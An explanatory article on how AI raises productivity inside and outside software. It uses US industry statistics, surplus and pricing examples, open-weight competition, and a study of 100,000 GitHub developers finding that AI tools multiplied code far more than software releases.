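# AI productivity gains inside and outside software, and the value that frontier labs and open-weight models create for users

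## Productivity, surplus and how AI models are sold

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text, images and computer code in response to written requests. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, economists have tried to measure what such models add to the economy. They want to know whether the productivity gains are mainly in software. They also want to know how much of the value goes to the people and firms that use AI, and how much to the companies that build it, above all the frontier labs (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

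The price of an AI tool determines how the lab and its customer split the value of a productivity gain. Suppose a coding tool saves a programmer ten hours a month. At the median US wage for software developers and testers, $64.44 an hour, those hours are worth about $644 to the employer. The employer keeps nearly all of that value if the tool costs $20 a month, but the lab gets most of it if the tool costs $600, even though the programmer saves the same amount of time.

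### Three meanings of "concentrated in software"

The phrase can refer to firms that sell software, or to the work of programmers, whoever employs them. It can also refer to spending, if customers put most of their AI budgets into coding products such as assistants that write and edit code.

Most software developers in the United States work outside the software industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, counts about 1.7 million software developer jobs in 2025. Software publishers accounted for 10% of them, finance and insurance for 11%, manufacturing for 8%, and computer systems design, which includes firms that write custom software for clients, for 29%. Even a generous definition of the industry that combines publishing and systems design covers only 39% of the jobs.

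Official statistics blur the picture further, because software publishing has no top-level category to itself. It belongs to the information sector, which, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information*, also takes in film and music companies, broadcasters, telephone companies, web search portals and data processors. The sector employed about 2.7 million people in September 2026, and the developers at software publishers come to roughly 6% of that. Custom programming, meanwhile, falls under professional services. (An older text of the classification, *511 Publishing Industries (except Internet)*, even treats the copying of packaged software as manufacturing, and its distribution online as information.)

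If AI doubled the speed of every programmer and did nothing for anyone else, a bank's developers would finish its new payment system sooner, and the gain would appear in the figures for finance. Gains from a carmaker's programmers would appear under manufacturing. The industry statistics could then show gains spread widely across the economy even though all of them came from one occupation.

A software publisher's output per hour can also rise without its programmers working any faster. This happens if a chatbot answers customers' questions and the company needs fewer support staff, or if the company sells the same program to twice as many buyers.

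A breakdown of AI sales by product is weak evidence about where productivity rose. Coding tools can process a great deal of text, so they could account for most of what firms pay for AI while saving little time. An office worker who drafts letters with a free chatbot might save an hour a day without adding anything to AI sales.

### Productivity, and what GDP leaves out

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the official US measure in *Office of Productivity and Technology* as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity compares the same output with all the inputs statisticians can count. These are labour and capital for the whole economy, and also energy, materials and bought-in services for single industries.

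The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the distinction using trench digging. Alice's ten workers dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so Bob spends the same as Alice for the same output, and their total factor productivity is equal. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, perhaps because he schedules work better or trains his drivers better. His total factor productivity is 50% higher than Alice's and Bob's.

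An AI service can have the same effect as the excavator. Suppose an insurer replaces eight of its ten clerks with a service that costs as much as those eight did, and handles the same number of claims. Its labour productivity is five times as high, but its total factor productivity has not risen.

In growth rates, for an economy with two inputs, the relation is approximately:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital) − (labour's share of costs × growth in labour)

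Suppose output grows by 5%, capital by 6% and hours by 1%, with the workforce's mix of skills unchanged, and capital's share is 0.4 and labour's 0.6. Total factor productivity then grows by 5 − 2.4 − 0.6 = 2%. Labour productivity grows by 4%, and the extra two points come from each worker having more equipment. AI data centres are capital, so building them can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity. A rise in total factor productivity would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because it is calculated as a remainder that also includes the effects of better management and economies of scale.

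Both measures start from recorded output, which can miss improvements in free services. Gross domestic product (GDP) values what a country produces mostly at the prices buyers pay. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model economy of two industries. One makes soap, and the other runs a free AI service and sells advertising slots to the soap maker. Statisticians record the payment for the slots but nothing for the AI service, since its users never pay for it. If the service became twice as good and the soap maker paid the same for its slots, GDP would not change. Digitopoly's *The Value of Free in GDP* (2017) makes the same point about web search, where an improvement counts only to the extent that it brings in more advertising money.

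Free services can even take something out of GDP. A family that plans its holiday with a free chatbot, where it used to pay a travel agent, removes the agent's fee from the total (until it spends the money on something else). *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) argues that in such cases the household itself produces the value, by combining a digital tool with its own time. National accounting conventions leave services that households produce for themselves outside GDP. (GDP-B, a measure that Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) propose in *GDP-B*, adds the value of free goods back in.)

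Free tools used at work, however, can add to GDP. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who uses a chatbot to translate a question into a customer's language. If that leads to more sales, the extra output enters GDP as the output of the salesperson's firm. Because the chatbot isn't counted among the firm's inputs, the firm's total factor productivity looks higher than it would with a full count.

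### Who gets the value

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus the cost of supplying the good.

Suppose an AI service has five possible users, who value a month of it at $100, $50, $20, $5 and $1, and that, for now, serving them costs nothing. At a price of $20, three of them subscribe. The first comes out $80 ahead, the second comes out $30 ahead, and the third breaks even, though we assume she still subscribes. Consumer surplus is $110 and producer surplus is $60. The $6 of value the other two would have had is lost. At a price of zero, all five use the service, so consumer surplus is $176 and producer surplus is zero.

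| Monthly price | Users | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2 | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| $20 | 3 | $110 | $60 | $170 |
| $0 | 5 | $176 | $0 | $176 |

When the price drops from $20 to zero, the users are $66 better off, but the recorded spending on the service that counts toward GDP falls by $60.

The table includes the top row because a seller without rivals would earn more at $50 and so would not choose $20. Usually a competitor pushes the price down. At $20, the two existing subscribers save $30 each, and the seller loses that $60 but gains $20 from a third subscriber. The seller's share of the total value, which economists call value capture, falls from 67% at $50 to 35% at $20.

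Real AI services cost money to run because every answer uses electricity and time on expensive chips. If each user costs $2 a month, producer surplus at the $20 price is $54, and at a price of zero the seller loses $10. Producer surplus also differs from profit, since a lab can earn a surplus on every answer it sells and still lose money over the year after paying fixed costs such as training. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) distinguishes training, a one-time fixed cost, from running the model, which adds a cost with every request, and gives an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4.

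The five users' valuations are hard to observe directly, because a sale shows only that the buyer values the service at its price or more, and use of a free service shows even less. Researchers therefore often measure willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the example of going without all AI tools for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. In a choice experiment, researchers offer people randomly varied sums and infer the good's value from who accepts.

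Willingness to accept (WTA) measures consumer surplus directly. The user who values the service at $100 and pays $20 for it would lose $100 of value by giving it up but save $20, so they would need a payment of $80, which equals their surplus. If the service were free, the same user would need $100. WTA measures surplus correctly only to the extent that people remember the saving when they answer. Averages can also mislead, because one person accounts for more than half of the total value in this small market when the price is zero. The mean valuation is then $35.20, while the median is $20.

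Firms that buy AI also get a surplus, which they keep as profit or pass on to customers as lower prices. Official statistics are therefore more likely to capture it than a household's gain from a free chatbot.

### From developer to user

Several companies may stand between a model and the person who reads its answer. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) describe the chain for business use in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. A developer trains the model. An inference provider runs it on its own computers and sells access ("inference" means running a trained model). An application, such as a code editor or a contract-review tool, sends the user's request to the provider and displays the reply. It does this through an API, a connection between one company's software and another's. Some applications go through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models over a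 single connection and charges a 5.5% fee on the credits its customers buy.

One company can do several of these jobs. OpenAI trains models, runs them and sells an application, ChatGPT. When different companies do these jobs, they split what the user pays. If a lawyer pays $50 a month for a contract tool and its maker spends $5 of that on model access, the lab gets at most $5.

Users pay in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price per person, while API customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model in several subscription plans and also at $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model generates).

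Many models generate reasoning tokens, a kind of working-out, before they answer, and OpenAI bills these as output even though they don't appear in the answer. At the rates OpenAI listed in 2026 for GPT-6 Pro, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, summarizing a 3,000-word contract in 750 words costs 9 cents without reasoning tokens and 54 cents with 9,000 of them. A low price per token can therefore be misleading, because a model at a fifth of the price saves nothing if it needs five times as many tokens.

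How customers pay also affects how much they use a model. A subscriber can keep asking questions, up to the plan's limits, as long as the answers have any value, but a firm that pays by the token has reason to stop when the next answer is worth less than it costs.

Who can run an AI model depends on who has access to its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer or its partners. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Many writers call these models "open-source", though developers often release the weights without the training data. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, as are models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and OpenAI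 released an open-weight model in the summer of 2025.

Once a model's weights are public, any company with the chips and software to run it can host it and sell access, as far as the licence allows. Together AI, Cerebras and Groq do this. These hosts didn't pay for the training, so they don't have to recoup that cost, and a customer who finds one too expensive can get the same model from another. This competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The developer can sell access too, but it has to match the other hosts, and it generally earns nothing from customers who choose them.

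Hosts running the same model weights can provide different service. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, compared hosts of six open models and found differences in speed, availability and quality as well as price. One host's version performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. A cheaper host may therefore be selling a worse version of a model under the same name.

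Open-weight models also limit what closed labs can charge. Suppose a firm values a closed model at $50 a month and an open-weight rival at $45, and competition among hosts has brought the rival's price down to $2. The firm would gain $43 a month by using the rival, so the closed lab can charge no more than $7 if it wants to keep the firm as a customer. This limit applies even if the firm never runs the open-weight model, so a small market share for such models would not show that they have little effect on prices.

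## US productivity statistics by industry

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per worker grew by 13.70% in the US information sector and by 2.17% in the whole economy. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) gives these figures and suggests that they may reflect an early effect of AI. But the sector's output per worker had been growing quickly for years, rising by an average of 7.68% a year between 2010 and 2026, against 1.22% for the economy.

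A sector's effect on national productivity depends on its size as well as its growth. Information has only 1.8% of US jobs, but its workers produce far more than average. The St. Louis Fed's starting values put real output per worker in early 2024 at about $585,000 in information and $143,000 in the whole economy. A sector with 1.8% of the jobs and about four times the average output per worker produces roughly 7% of the country's output. Its contribution to national growth is approximately that share times its own growth:

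0.07 × 13.70 = 0.96 percentage points

That is 44% of national growth, from a sector with fewer than one job in fifty. But information would presumably have grown without AI too, as it did in the 2010s. Its growth above the long-run average was 13.70 − 7.68 = 6.02 points, which contributes much less:

0.07 × 6.02 = 0.42 percentage points

If AI caused all of that and did nothing anywhere else, national productivity would still have grown by 1.75% without it, well above the 1.22% average. More than half of the economy's improvement on its own average came from other sectors. (The averages include the recent fast years, so the sector's trend before AI was probably a little lower and the excess a little larger.)

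### Wider groups of AI-heavy industries

*AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, reports an analysis by Eric Basmajian, the founder of EPB Research, of the sectors usually thought to use AI most. He found that output per worker in information, professional services and finance combined had grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from 2.2% a year between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

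The three AI-heavy sectors have about 15% of the jobs and produce roughly a quarter of private output. They therefore contributed about 0.7 points of the pickup (0.25 × 2.8), and the other sectors contributed nearly 0.4 (0.75 × 0.5). By this arithmetic, about two-thirds of the pickup came from the AI-heavy sectors. But they also include banks, law firms and consultancies, so the category is much wider than software.

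In November 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley published a finer breakdown of 64 industries and classed 12 of them as highly exposed to AI. 财联社's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a digest of bank research from a Chinese financial news agency, reports the results. Overall output per worker grew by 2.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the 12 highly exposed industries contributed 2.0 percentage points, or 83% of the growth. Output per worker grew by 6.8% in those industries and by 0.8% in moderately exposed ones, and fell by 0.7% in the least exposed.

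The 83% makes the change look bigger than it was. A year earlier, the highly exposed industries contributed 1.4 points and the others 1.0, so total growth was also 2.4% then. The exposed industries sped up, but the others slowed by just as much. If AI had simply added to existing growth, the total should have risen.

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) measured how concentrated productivity growth was across industries, without sorting them by AI exposure. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.2% a year in 2010–2019 to 2.5% a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025. For the later period, they added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest. Industries with falling productivity pulled the running total below zero, and it stayed there until they had included about 64% of the economy's value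 added (what firms sell minus what they buy from other firms). The remaining 36% therefore produced all of the net growth. Growth was less concentrated before the pandemic.

Two of the four leading contributors, retail trade and real estate, have little to do with software. The other two were information and professional, scientific and technical services. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than information's, even though manufacturers report using AI less. Within information, the contributions shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing, hosting and publishing, which includes software. Within professional services, much of the growth came from computer systems design. These detailed figures are better evidence of gains in the software industry than the sector totals, because they separate software from telecommunications and legal services.

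### When the pickup began

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent national pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. They point out that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

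According to Human Resources Director, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times dates the upturn to 2022, when interest rates were rising and well before today's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). ChatGPT came out only in November of that year and can hardly have transformed many firms within months. But productivity in AI-heavy industries may also have had a separate, later acceleration. In Morgan Stanley's data, its growth sped up markedly from the end of 2024, which fits the spread of AI much better.

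For the San Francisco Fed, Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compared output per hour with total factor productivity in US business:

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour | Annual growth in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022, but total factor productivity has grown only 0.2 points faster. Investment and more intense use of existing workers and equipment together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Most of the pickup therefore resembles Bob's excavator in the earlier example, because it comes from workers having more equipment or firms using what they already have more intensively.

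Slow growth in total factor productivity doesn't rule out a boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into periods of high and low growth. Using labour productivity data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability that the US is in a high-growth period, compared with 21% using total factor productivity. When the economists reran the model on data ending in 1997, during the computer and internet boom, labour productivity again gave the more optimistic signal. A gap between the two measures is to be expected early in a boom, but it would also appear if companies were just buying a lot of equipment.

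If AI were behind the growth, industries that use it more should have improved more. Çakır Melek and Miller found that where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, an industry's productivity grew about 2 points faster. But AI use explained only 19% of the variation in growth between industries, and less than 3% of the variation in how far each industry's contribution to national growth had changed. Fast-growing industries may also simply be readier to buy AI. Li found that professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education did not, though all three use AI heavily. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, found faster growth in highly exposed sectors than elsewhere, but little change from the earlier trend at any level of exposure.

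These studies may already be out of date. Li's industry comparison ends in 2025, so it misses much of the year in which the information industry grew by 13.70%. Soto and colleagues published in July 2026, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June. Both were probably too early to use the latest annual GDP revision, which Morgan Stanley says widened the gap between AI-heavy industries and the rest. Repeating the same tests on current figures might well show more concentration.

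The national figures are unsettled too. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas at first saw no sign of AI in the aggregate data, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. By August, Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) put the past year's growth in output per hour at about 2%, only slightly above the 2004–2019 trend. Klein notes that statisticians calculate output per hour from separate series for spending, prices and hours, all open to error and revision. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS puts annual productivity growth at 1.3% in 2013–2019 and 2.4% since 2022, but considers the data too limited to attribute the difference to AI.

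### Falling payrolls

Output per worker also rises when a firm cuts staff and maintains its sales. Human Resources Director calculates from official data that from late 2022 to mid-2026 the information sector's payrolls shrank by 10% while its real output grew by 35%. Output per job therefore rose by 50% (1.35 ÷ 0.90), to about 19% above its 2005–2022 trend. If the sector had produced the same output with its original workforce, output per job would have been only about 7% above trend, so more than half of the excess comes from the smaller workforce.

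It is hard to tell whether AI made those cuts possible. If AI lets nine people do the work of ten, cutting the tenth job raises output per worker. But many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and cutting surplus staff would raise output per worker even without AI. That effect should fade once the surplus staff have left, so it is hard to attribute growth of 13.70% in the year to mid-2026, more than three years after the turn, to over-hiring alone.

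Morgan Stanley found falling employment in about half of the 12 industries it considered highly exposed to AI. Data processing and software were losing jobs at an increasing rate while their output grew rapidly, as one would expect if AI were replacing staff. But securities firms increased both output and employment, and legal services added staff while output stayed flat.

The job cuts also mean that the multiplication at the start of this section overstates the information sector's contribution. Output per worker in the sector is four times the average, so losing jobs there lowers the national average. The sector's employment has shrunk by about 3% a year since 2022. Multiplying that rate by the gap between the sector's shares of output and jobs (7% − 1.8%) gives a loss of about 0.16 points a year, which reduces the sector's contribution from 0.96 points to about 0.8.

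The St. Louis Fed divides the sector's output by the number of employees on payrolls, which leaves out the self-employed. If a software company replaces employees with freelancers, the sector can look more productive even if the same number of people do the same work.

### Software prices

Statisticians often estimate the output of a service industry by dividing its revenue by a price index, so an error in the index causes an error in measured output. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its accounting program, raises the price from $100 to $110 and sells as many copies as before. Measured real output stays the same if statisticians treat the increase as inflation, but rises by 10% if they treat it as payment for a better product. Software prices have risen recently, and Carollo and colleagues think that added AI features may be part of the reason. If the index treats the price increases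 for those features as inflation, the official figures understate the industry's productivity.

The error could go the other way for AI services. Suppose the price of a token halves and a lab's revenue stays the same because customers use twice as many tokens. A price index based on the price per token would double the lab's measured real output, even if customers needed the extra tokens to do the same jobs as before. Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort the measured output of services.

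### Producing AI and using it

The information sector both sells and uses AI. Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output (its total sales, before subtracting what it buys from others). A lab may pay much of its revenue to a cloud company for computing power, but data processing is also part of the information sector.

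These sales can raise the sector's productivity without making anyone else in it more efficient. Suppose the information sector has 2.7 million workers who each produce $600,000 a year. If AI labs and their cloud suppliers add $50 billion of annual output with 20,000 new staff, and nothing else changes, the sector's output per worker rises by 2.3%.

The price of AI also affects which industry's statistics show a productivity gain. Suppose a law firm with 50 staff buys nothing from other firms and bills its clients $10 million a year, so its output per worker is $200,000. It then adopts an AI service that lets 40 people do the same work. If the service costs $1 million a year, the firm's value added falls to $9 million, and its output per worker rises by 12.5% to $225,000. The other $1 million counts as output of the information sector. If the firm can use a free model instead, its value added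 stays at $10 million and its output per worker rises by 25%. The AI saves the same amount of work in both cases, but the higher its price, the more of the gain appears in the information sector rather than in the industries that use it.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in estimating how much AI could add to future productivity growth in the US and Europe. Their model has an upstream sector that innovates and a downstream sector that uses the innovations. In the model, AI raises total factor productivity upstream and helps downstream firms make better use of their intangible capital (assets such as software and know-how).

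Much of the recent US growth seems to come from producing AI infrastructure, which adds to measured output before anyone saves time by using it. Morgan Stanley attributes the acceleration in its 12 industries mainly to output connected with investment in this infrastructure, rather than to firms across the economy reorganizing their work. In an estimate reported in the same Chinese digest, Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies credits information-processing equipment, software and data centres with 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in US GDP over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. Imports complicate that figure, because a server made abroad adds to US investment but not to US production. Soto and colleagues find that in quarters when such imports rose sharply, they offset much of the contribution from investment.

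Real gains from using AI may not show up in the industry figures. A programmer who writes code faster doesn't raise the firm's output if another step holds up the release. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives see larger gains than their firms' measured results show.

### Productivity in other countries

Firms in Britain, Canada and continental Europe can buy most of the same AI services as American firms, but most of the companies that sell them are American. If AI use were driving the US productivity pickup, those economies should show a pickup too. Burn-Murdoch found barely any in each of them, although the Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever (2026) had suggested in January that the boom might be spreading, in *America Inc’s productivity boom may be going global*.

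Interest rates also rose in those countries in 2022, so higher rates alone can't explain why the US pulled ahead. The size of the US technology industry is a likelier reason. *Signs of recovery in comparative UK economic growth* (Wren-Lewis, 2026) attributes the faster growth of US GDP since 2024 in large part to the AI boom in that industry. GDP in Canada and the UK was about 2.5% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than its 2024 average, and the other large rich economies did worse.

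Comparing the US with Britain is complicated because Britain's official productivity figures depend on a flawed survey of workers. Those figures show output per hour falling by 0.2% a year over the two years to mid-2026. The Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* replaces the survey with payroll and tax records and finds growth of 1.1% a year. Britain may therefore have had a productivity recovery that doesn't appear in its official statistics.

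AI doesn't seem to be the main cause of the recovery in British productivity growth. Growth improved in 12 of 19 sectors, including retail, transport and health, and information and communications contributed only marginally more than in the late 2010s. The share of British businesses using AI doubled in three years, to 46%, but only about one in twenty uses it extensively, so we can't learn much from the British figures about the effects of heavy AI use.

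### Profit margins outside technology

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, uses profit margins to argue that the benefits of AI haven't spread beyond technology companies. *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reports his argument and a warning that mainstream companies are pulling back on AI spending.

Margins are a poor guide to productivity, however, because competition can force firms to pass the gains on to customers. Suppose every accountant in a city charges $100 for a tax return that costs $90 to prepare, all of it wages. AI cuts the cost to $72, and competition brings the price down to $80. The profit margin stays at 10%, even though accountants now prepare 25% more returns per hour and customers save $20 on each. Slok's argument is stronger for the first firms to adopt AI, because they should earn higher margins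 until their rivals catch up.

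## From written code to released software: a study of 100,000 developers

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to test whether programmers who write code faster also finish more software, which industry statistics can't show. It estimates that three generations of AI coding tools together led developers to produce 17.3 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases.

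The developers all use GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Anyone can look up the history of its 395 million public projects. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also gave the economists confidential records of who used its Copilot coding tools and when. (Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of them, Demirer and Musolff, are paid research consultants for Microsoft.)

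### The stages of software production

Lines of code make up files. When a programmer finishes a set of related changes, she records them as a commit, with a short description, so that she can undo them together if they cause trouble. She then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review her commits and merge them into the main version of the program. Each project has its own repository, the folder that holds its code and history. From time to time the project's owners publish a release, a numbered version with a list of changes.

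Suppose a programmer adds a dark mode to a calendar app. She changes 400 lines in 12 files, records the work in five commits and sends them to a colleague for review in one pull request. The feature reaches users in the next monthly release, together with everyone else's work. If AI writes the 400 lines in a minute but the colleague can't review them until Friday, users don't get dark mode any sooner.

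Demirer and colleagues counted each developer's weekly output at every stage. For releases, they took the projects a developer had worked on in the previous twelve weeks and counted how many published at least one release that week. This measure is fairly coarse because it stays the same when a project goes from one release a week to three or puts twice as many new features into each release.

### Three generations of coding tools

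Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines as a developer types. GitHub launched the first widely used one, Copilot, in June 2022.

Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, became common in early 2025. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits several files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes while the developer watches and approves the changes.

Autonomous agents followed in May 2025. A developer hands over a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works alone on a remote computer until it has a pull request ready for review. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's coding agent work like this, but the two kinds of agent overlap because Codex and Claude Code can both run in either mode.

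The economists identified many of the users by traces the tools leave in public code. For instance, Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they dated a developer's adoption from her first commit to such a file.

### Comparing adopters with developers a year earlier

Developers often try a new tool when they start a busy stretch of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase in activity to the tool.

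To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly busy one year earlier and never visibly adopted any of the tools. Suppose a developer first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025. Her match had to have opened a pull request on 10 June 2024, and among the available candidates they chose the one whose number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks was closest to hers. (For tools that they tracked through subscriptions, they matched by week instead of by day.)

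The study takes its comparison group from 2024 because many developers in 2025 were using AI privately, without leaving a trace on GitHub. Comparing known AI users with these private users would make the tools appear to have no effect. The drawback is that the estimates also include anything else that changed for developers between 2024 and 2025.

They then divided each developer's weekly output by her average before adoption, and subtracted the same figure for her match. If an adopter's commits rose from 4 a week to 9 while her match's rose from 4 to 5, the estimated effect is 125% − 25% = 100%. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because activity jumps in the first weeks while people experiment.

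In the 11 weeks before adoption, adopters and their matches followed nearly the same path on every measure. This absence of a pre-trend, as economists call it, suggests that the adopters weren't already pulling ahead. But they may still have taken up the tool just as a big project began.

The economists therefore ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. Both groups of adopters had a burst of activity that soon faded. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were up 14% for GitHub Pro, which is within the range of chance, and 23% for Docker. Interactive AI agents raised commits by 109%. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy people adopting new tools, about 86 percentage points of the agents' effect would remain.

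The result for releases is much less certain. Releases rose by 12% among Docker adopters and by 20% among adopters of interactive agents, and chance could explain the eight-point gap. Docker is useful, so it may have caused some of the 12% increase. Still, these checks give good reason to believe that agents greatly increased coding, but only weak reason to believe that they increased releases at all.

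The timing of model upgrades is better evidence that the tools themselves matter. The effect on commits among the earliest Claude Code users held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change, saw no such rise.

### How the gains shrink

The table gives the increase at each stage for each generation of tools, and the combined multiple.

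| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Repositories | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

The combined multiple is one plus the three effects, which for commits is 1 + 0.36 + 1.09 + 0.34 = 2.8. No single group of developers went through all three steps, because the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the other figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

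The study gives no separate figure for autonomous agents' effect on releases, since these agents can't publish a release themselves. But some of the developers behind the 20% figure for interactive agents also used autonomous ones, so it probably includes some of the autonomous agents' effect.

The 17.3 figure overstates how much useful code people produced, because line counts are easy to inflate and agents tend to write long-winded code. Commits and pull requests are more reliable measures, but the gains in releases are still much smaller than the gains in either.

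Averaging across developers also makes the gains look larger than they are for software as a whole. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only from 101 to 112, or 11%. In the study, the least active developers gained far more than the busiest. Among the most active tenth on each measure, interactive agents raised commits by 12% and left releases roughly unchanged, though the economists capped extreme values, which may hide some large gains in this group. If busy developers write most of the software that people use, total output rose by much less than 30%.

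The release figure could also be too low. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues had to leave out everyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption, which removed about five in six of the Claude Code users. If AI helped some of those people publish their first program, the estimate doesn't include that effect.

Releases rose by 29% for Claude Code users but hardly at all for users of GitHub's interactive agent or Codex. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may attract more skilled programmers, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

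### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues use the weak-link argument to explain why 17 times as much code led to so few extra releases. Economists such as Michael Kremer and Charles Jones developed this argument for production in general. If a product needs several steps, and more of one can't make up for less of another, the slowest step limits total output.

In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is zero, a stage needs the two in fixed proportions, just as a car needs one body and four wheels, so extra wheels are worthless. When σ is above one, enough code could make up for almost any shortage of review.

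If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output. With θ = 0.5, for example, 1% more code raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%, at least at first. The economists estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3.

As an illustration, take a single stage that gives code and human effort equal weights, so that θ = 0.5. Doubling the code multiplies output by:

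[0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Output rises by 21%. As the amount of code grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. Unlimited code therefore raises output by only 26%, and ten times as much code produces nearly all of that gain.

The limit depends heavily on σ. With the same equal weights, unlimited code would double output if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75. If σ were 1 or higher, output would have no limit.

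Demirer and colleagues estimated the two numbers using autocomplete, because it helps only with writing lines. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75 at every stage. If we start from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines and apply the formula five times, the predicted gains (with measured gains in parentheses) are 54% (51%) for files, 30% (36%) for commits, 19% (11%) for pull requests, 13% (14%) for repositories and 9% (10%) for releases. The fit is close, but the economists chose two numbers to match five and describe the exercise as suggestive.

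With these values, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must also help with later steps, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer.

### What would loosen the limit

The formula holds human effort fixed, but people can shift time between tasks. Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours reviewing, testing and releasing it, and every program needs equal time on both. If AI does all the writing and she still spends 20 hours on the rest, she releases no more than before. She can release twice as much by spending the 20 hours she saved on the later steps.

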